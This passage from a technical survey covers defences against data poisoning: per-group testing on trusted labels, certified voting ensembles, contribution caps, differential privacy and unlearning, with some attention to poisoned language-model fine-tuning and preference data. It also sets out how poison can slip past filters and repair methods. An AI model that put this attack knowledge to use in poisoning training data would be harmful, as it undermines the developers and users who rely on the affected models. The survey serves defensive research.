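They call the attempt unsuccessful because getting attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by over 35 points. Stopping at epoch 5 was still a reasonable compromise, since it cut attack success by two-thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by under 5 points. A developer who can tolerate some remaining risk might accept that, although nobody has shown that stopping early works against a subpopulation attack.

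### Defences that use a different cue

Some backdoor defences assume that poison is easy to learn, because a trigger is a simple, consistent pattern. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes one that collects the examples with the lowest losses and uses them to train a strongly backdoored model, which then identifies the rest of the poison. A filter like this should spare minority examples that are hard to learn. But Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that poison won't be easy to learn when an attacker can add only a little of it. Flipped-label poison also has no trigger, and JTT's first model misclassified 98% of it, so a search for low losses would probably miss it.

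Other defences compare the training data with a small set of clean examples, typically between 10 and 1,000. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these defences to remove minority data too, because a random clean set will contain very little of it, but they didn't test this. For example, a random sample of 100 genuine Waterbirds images has about a 31% chance of containing no waterbirds on land. They suggest that a clean set with equal numbers from every group might solve the problem, but warn that it may be hard to find enough labelled minority examples and to keep the set free of poison.

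### Newer methods that try to tell them apart

The most thoroughly tested recent method, POTER, also relies on a clean set. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, start with reference images that have trusted labels and come from the rare groups. Within each class, they calculate the cheapest way to shift the training set's weight onto the reference images, where moving weight between dissimilar images costs more. Each training image i gets a score f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Its weight in training is then

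$$w_i\propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where τ controls how much the weights vary. A landbird on land that someone has labelled "waterbird" doesn't closely resemble the reference waterbirds, so it gets a low weight. A real waterbird on land gets a high one.

Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping labels only in the rare groups. They call this label noise, but with two classes it is the same as the flipped-label attack Gupta and colleagues used. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for POTER and for kNN-RAD, a method from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) that corrects labels to match those of similar examples.

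| Labels flipped in the rare groups | Wrong labels per right label | kNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 72.6% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 17.9% | 82.4% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 78.3% |

kNN-RAD collapses once wrong labels are as common as right ones, presumably because an image's neighbours are then wrong too. POTER still works at that point because it has outside information, and it has a lot of it. The reference set contains 599 trusted images from the two rare groups, while the training set has only 240. With about 60 reference images, worst-group accuracy was still 89.8%, but in that test the researchers hadn't flipped any training labels. They also say that groups missing entirely from the reference set remain an open problem, which matters because an attacker may choose a group that the developer never thought to include.

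*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) similarly uses a trusted set with group labels, estimating how each training example affects performance on that set. With simulated label noise, the method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero. With clean data, it gave most minority examples more weight than other examples.

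Other methods track how predictions change during training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that a model's uncertainty alone can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard but correct one, so it also measures how often the model's prediction matches the given label. Predictions for hard, correctly labelled images match the label some of the time, while predictions for mislabelled images mostly continue to differ from it. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) also tracks predictions over time to avoid discarding hard, correctly labelled examples.

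These signals work better against ordinary labelling mistakes than against a concentrated attack. If most of a group's labels are wrong in the same way, a filter based on these signals could remove the correctly labelled examples, as TRIM can.

When the attacker has used wrong labels, people can often tell poison from minority data where these methods can't. On Waterbirds, JTT flagged about 440 of 4,900 images as hard, and a careful annotator could tell a mislabelled sparrow from a mallard in a forest. The same check on CelebA would cover roughly 19,000 photographs. Reviewing the flagged images wouldn't help against clean-label poison, and like JTT it would miss poison that the first model had already learned to fit.

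## Protection that does not rely on filtering

The easiest protection that leaves the training data unchanged is to test the finished model on each group, using examples whose labels the developer trusts. Developers can also train in a way that limits how much a few training examples can change a prediction, restrict how much data any one source contributes, or repair a model after it has been poisoned.

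### Checking each group on trusted data

Suppose a trusted test set has 10,000 images in 100 equal groups, and poisoning lowers accuracy on one group from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 50/100 = 0.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from a sampling error of about 0.3 points. The drop is easy to see when accuracy is measured separately for each group.

Smaller drops are harder to catch. A healthy model with a true accuracy of 90% makes ten errors on average in a group of 100, but it has a 4% chance of making 16 or more. With 100 groups, about four healthy ones would reach that number in every test. To keep the chance of any false alarm under 5%, the developer can divide 5% by the number of groups (the Bonferroni correction). A group then raises an alarm only if a healthy model would make that many errors at most 0.05% of the time. The exact binomial probabilities give these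 thresholds:

| Test images in the group | Errors that raise an alarm | Drop that the test catches 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 62 | 7 points |
| 100 | 22 | 15 points |
| 25 | 9 | 32 points |

For a group of 100 images, correcting for 100 comparisons raises the smallest detectable drop in accuracy from about 9 points to 15. Shrinking the group to 25 images raises it much more. These figures also hold only if the clean accuracy is known to be 90%. If the developer has only one clean score, measured on a different 100 images, the smallest detectable drop is roughly 24 points.

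A test with 100 examples per group would easily catch the worst attacks on the small CIFAR-10 network at α = 2, which lowered accuracy in five groups by an average of 48 points. It would miss most of the worst attacks on the small film-review model, where the average drop was about 6 points.

The trusted labels need to come from a different pool than the training data. If a developer sets aside part of a poisoned pool for testing and α is 1, half of the group's test labels are wrong. A model that gets every member of the group wrong and a model that gets every member right then both score 50% on the group.

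The impossibility theorem does not apply when the developer has trusted labels, because the developer can use them to tell which of the theorem's two scenarios is real. Trusted labels don't repair the model, but they help the developer find which group's training data to review. If that group has 100 clean training examples and 200 poison points, an annotator has only 300 labels to review.

### Groups nobody thought to define

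Jagielski and colleagues point out that a validation set helps only if the developer knows which groups an attacker might choose. A developer who doesn't know can cluster the trusted images, much as an attacker would with ClusterMatch. The clusters are safer if they come from a network that wasn't trained on the untrusted labels, because the poison then can't influence them.

The developer's clusters won't match the attacker's exactly, which dilutes the signal. If the 100 test images in the attacked group are spread evenly over ten of the developer's groups, a 50-point loss becomes a 5-point loss in each. The chance that at least one of the ten groups triggers an alarm is then about one in four.

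Making the clusters smaller is a poor solution because it leaves too few test images in each. When Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 400 clusters, some didn't appear in the test set at all. Overlapping groups work better. With 1,000 groups of 100 images, each image belongs to ten groups on average, and the stricter correction raises the smallest detectable drop only from 15 points to 17. A developer can therefore test many combinations of features and several clusterings, provided that each group stays large. However they divide the data, they still can't test a group that has no trusted examples.

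### Voting among models trained on separate data

Certified defences offer a guarantee that holds for every possible attack up to a certain size. The best-known one comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k slices. The rule uses only the example itself (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so adding one example can't move the others.
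2. The developer trains a separate model on each slice, with a fixed random seed and a fixed data order.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the most popular label wins.

One added or removed example changes one slice and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction can't change until the attacker has made more than

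$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes. (If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, n₂ counts as one higher.) With 50 models and a vote of 34 to 10, the prediction withstands any 12 changes. Flipping the label of an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

Levine and Feizi also designed a version of the defence against attackers who can only flip labels. Because these attackers can't alter the inputs, all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled training set, and only the labels need to be divided among them. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The median guarantee is the largest number of training-set changes after which at least half of all test images provably keep a correct prediction.

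| Changes covered | Models | Accuracy without poison | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or removed images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Added or removed images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Added or removed images | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Flipped labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Flipped labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Flipped labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

More models allow a larger lead, but each one learns from less data. Without shared features, the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the benefit.

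A guarantee against nine changes is far too small for a typical subpopulation attack. Jagielski and colleagues used 126 poisoned examples to raise the error on one CIFAR-10 group by 74 percentage points, in a training set half as large. The guarantee against 392 flips is relevant to an attacker who flips existing labels, as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but it doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 attack, which added images.

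The median is also calculated over the whole test set, and members of a rare group probably have smaller guarantees. If a group has 240 of the 50,000 images, each slice contains about five of them on average when there are 50 slices, and fewer than one when there are 250. Many of the models are then trained on few or no examples from the group, so they are more likely to disagree.

Some guarantees exceed the size of the group. If an image from that group of 240 has a guarantee of 392 flips, the models would keep their prediction for it even if every label in the group changed. The models must be relying on labels from other groups, so they aren't locally dependent and the theorem doesn't apply to them. If the group's correct labels really were different, the same models would get the image wrong even after training on all 240 of them.

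Voting may not help much against attacks larger than the guarantee covers, either. A random split gives every slice roughly the same α as the whole training set, so at α = 2 most models train on about twice as many wrong labels as right ones in the targeted group. When correct labels are in the majority, voting could still cancel some of the mistakes that only some of the models make.

### Larger guarantees and what they cost

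Later work has improved the guarantee but has not closed the gap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which uses each example in several overlapping slices. *Run-Off Election* (2023) changes the vote instead. The models first vote as usual, and then every model votes again for whichever of the two most popular labels it scores higher.

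With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the run-off raised the share of test images that provably stay correct after 60 changes to the training data from 9.3% to 12.4%. Training 16 models on every slice raised it to 15.0%. The run-off requires no extra training. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for the version of Finite Aggregation that trains 16 times as many models.

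*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a conjecture which, if true, means that these voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

The standard guarantee assumes that one flipped label is enough to take over a whole model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this pessimistic assumption with a calculation of how many flips an attacker needs to take over each model. The calculation uses very wide networks, which behave like a weighted vote of the training labels. Labels on images similar to the test image generally count for more, and an attacker does best by flipping the most influential labels first.

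On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000, so heavy splitting made this kind of model less robust. Both figures are below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi reported for a different kind of model. A single unsplit model still had some guaranteed accuracy with up to 1,000 flips (2% of the training labels). The calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the most scalable version needs strong regularisation. This limits the effect of individual labels, so it is likely to make unusual groups harder to learn.

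*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied voting to language models. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 slices and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the vote to a different valid tool call. The maximum possible with 500 models is about 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous on these requests.

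The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. That comparison doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy, because it doesn't include a single model trained on all the data. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the models in parallel could remove the delay. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so poison in the original training text could affect all 500 models.

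Ghitu and Wicker also tested voting against a real attack that poisoned 10% of a preference dataset. With 20 models voting, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. The guarantee covers far less poison than 10%, so voting can help beyond its proven limit. The test doesn't establish how well voting would work when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones in a group.

Training many models need not take longer than training one. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) trained networks on 1.28 million small ImageNet images, making each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, but classifying the test images took six to eight times as long.

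Some data don't split well. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) considers networks that learn from links between items, such as citations between papers. When an attacker can change both labels and links, the data can be split into only about ten slices, and the resulting guarantee is hardly usable against even one change.

### Limiting what one source can contribute

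The voting guarantee holds up to a certain number of poisoned examples, but a real attacker may find accounts harder to obtain than examples. If a developer assigns slices by contributor, one account can affect only one model, however many examples it submits. A guarantee that covered nine poisoned examples then covers nine malicious accounts. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation applies the same idea to time, training each model on data from a different period. Its guarantee covers attacks that start too late or are too short to change the vote.

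Such methods require provenance records that show who supplied each example, who supplied its label, and when. These records let a developer compare how different sources label the same group, or retrain without one source and see whether the model's performance on a group recovers, though they don't prevent poisoning. A developer who has an independent reason to trust one source more than another can also use them to distinguish the theorem's two worlds. Otherwise, the records show only that the sources disagree.

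Capping how much each account can contribute forces an attacker to use more accounts. If an attacker needs 400 poison points and each account can contribute five, the attack takes 80 accounts. A cap on each account's contribution to any one group is more useful than a cap on its total contribution, because the poison is concentrated in the targeted group. Neither cap helps much if accounts are easy to create. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Jagielski and colleagues note that someone with a few accounts could easily meet that requirement.

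The theorem assumes that the attacker can add as many points as the smallest group has members. Caps work by keeping the attacker below that number, so they don't contradict the theorem. But they can harm the groups they are meant to protect. If one hospital supplies nearly all the records for a rare disease, a cap discards genuine data that nobody else can replace.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example during training, usually by shrinking large gradients and adding random noise. Ignoring a small extra term, it guarantees that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller ε means stronger protection. For m changed examples the limit is

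$$\Pr[\text{outcome after } m \text{ changes}]\le e^{m\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome without them}]$$

Suppose a clean model has a 5% chance of misclassifying some input. With ε = 1, three poison points raise the limit on that chance above 100%, so the guarantee provides no protection. With ε = 0.01, the limit after 100 poison points is 13.6%, which would be useful protection.

That protection has a price, because the limit applies equally to genuine examples. Take a group of g training examples that all have the same label, and suppose the developer wants the model to be right 95% of the time whichever label is correct. Changing all g labels must then be able to raise the probability of one answer from 5% to 95%, which requires

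$$0.95\le 0.05\,e^{g\varepsilon}\quad\Rightarrow\quad g\ge\frac{\ln 19}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{2.9}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.01, the group needs at least 295 members. Most of the groups in the benchmark attacks were smaller than that.

For smaller groups, the model has to rely on similar groups instead, so the theorem does not apply to differential privacy for the same reason it does not apply to the voting models, which is that both give up local dependence. If the guarantee covers contributors instead of examples, m becomes the number of malicious accounts, which is often more realistic to limit, but the model can then learn less from a group with few contributors.

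### Tracing poison and removing it

If a developer finds all the poison, retraining without it solves the problem. Machine unlearning is meant to reach the same result with less computation by adjusting the finished model. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy law, where the developer knows exactly which records to remove.

A developer rarely has a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studies this problem for backdoors and explains that retraining, normally the standard that unlearning methods try to match, fails when some of the poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again from the remaining examples. The paper's method works from a partial list, and unlearning with it reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

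An incomplete list of the poison should be less of a problem for subpopulation attacks, because correctly labelled members of the group counteract whatever remains. If an attack has α = 2 and the developer finds three-quarters of the poison, removing it and retraining lowers α to 0.5. On the small CIFAR-10 network, label flipping did about a third as much damage at α = 0.5 as at α = 2. Unlearning without retraining may be harder, because the model probably uses many of the same parameters for the poison and for genuine members of the group, and weakening them could leave the group no better off.

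Unlearning can fail even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, gave each method the full list, including up to 5,000 flipped labels in CIFAR-10. The results varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 examples but not when removing 5,000. These attacks were much larger than most subpopulation attacks, and overall accuracy can't show whether one damaged group has recovered.

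Attackers can also target the repair process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that makes some unlearning algorithms run much more slowly when the attacker later asks for the poison to be removed.

A voting ensemble offers an exact alternative, because each example affects only one model and the developer can retrain just the affected models. This works well for a handful of points, but 126 poison points that fall at random into 50 slices of the training data would reach about 46 of them, so the developer would have to retrain nearly every model.

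Finding the poison is therefore the main difficulty. *Delta-Influence* uses influence functions to trace a model's bad behaviour back to training examples, then unlearns them. Someone still has to supply an input that the model gets wrong, along with its correct label. Tracing and unlearning avoid the theorem's limits only because they use this outside knowledge, which in practice is likely to come from a complaint or a test on trusted data.
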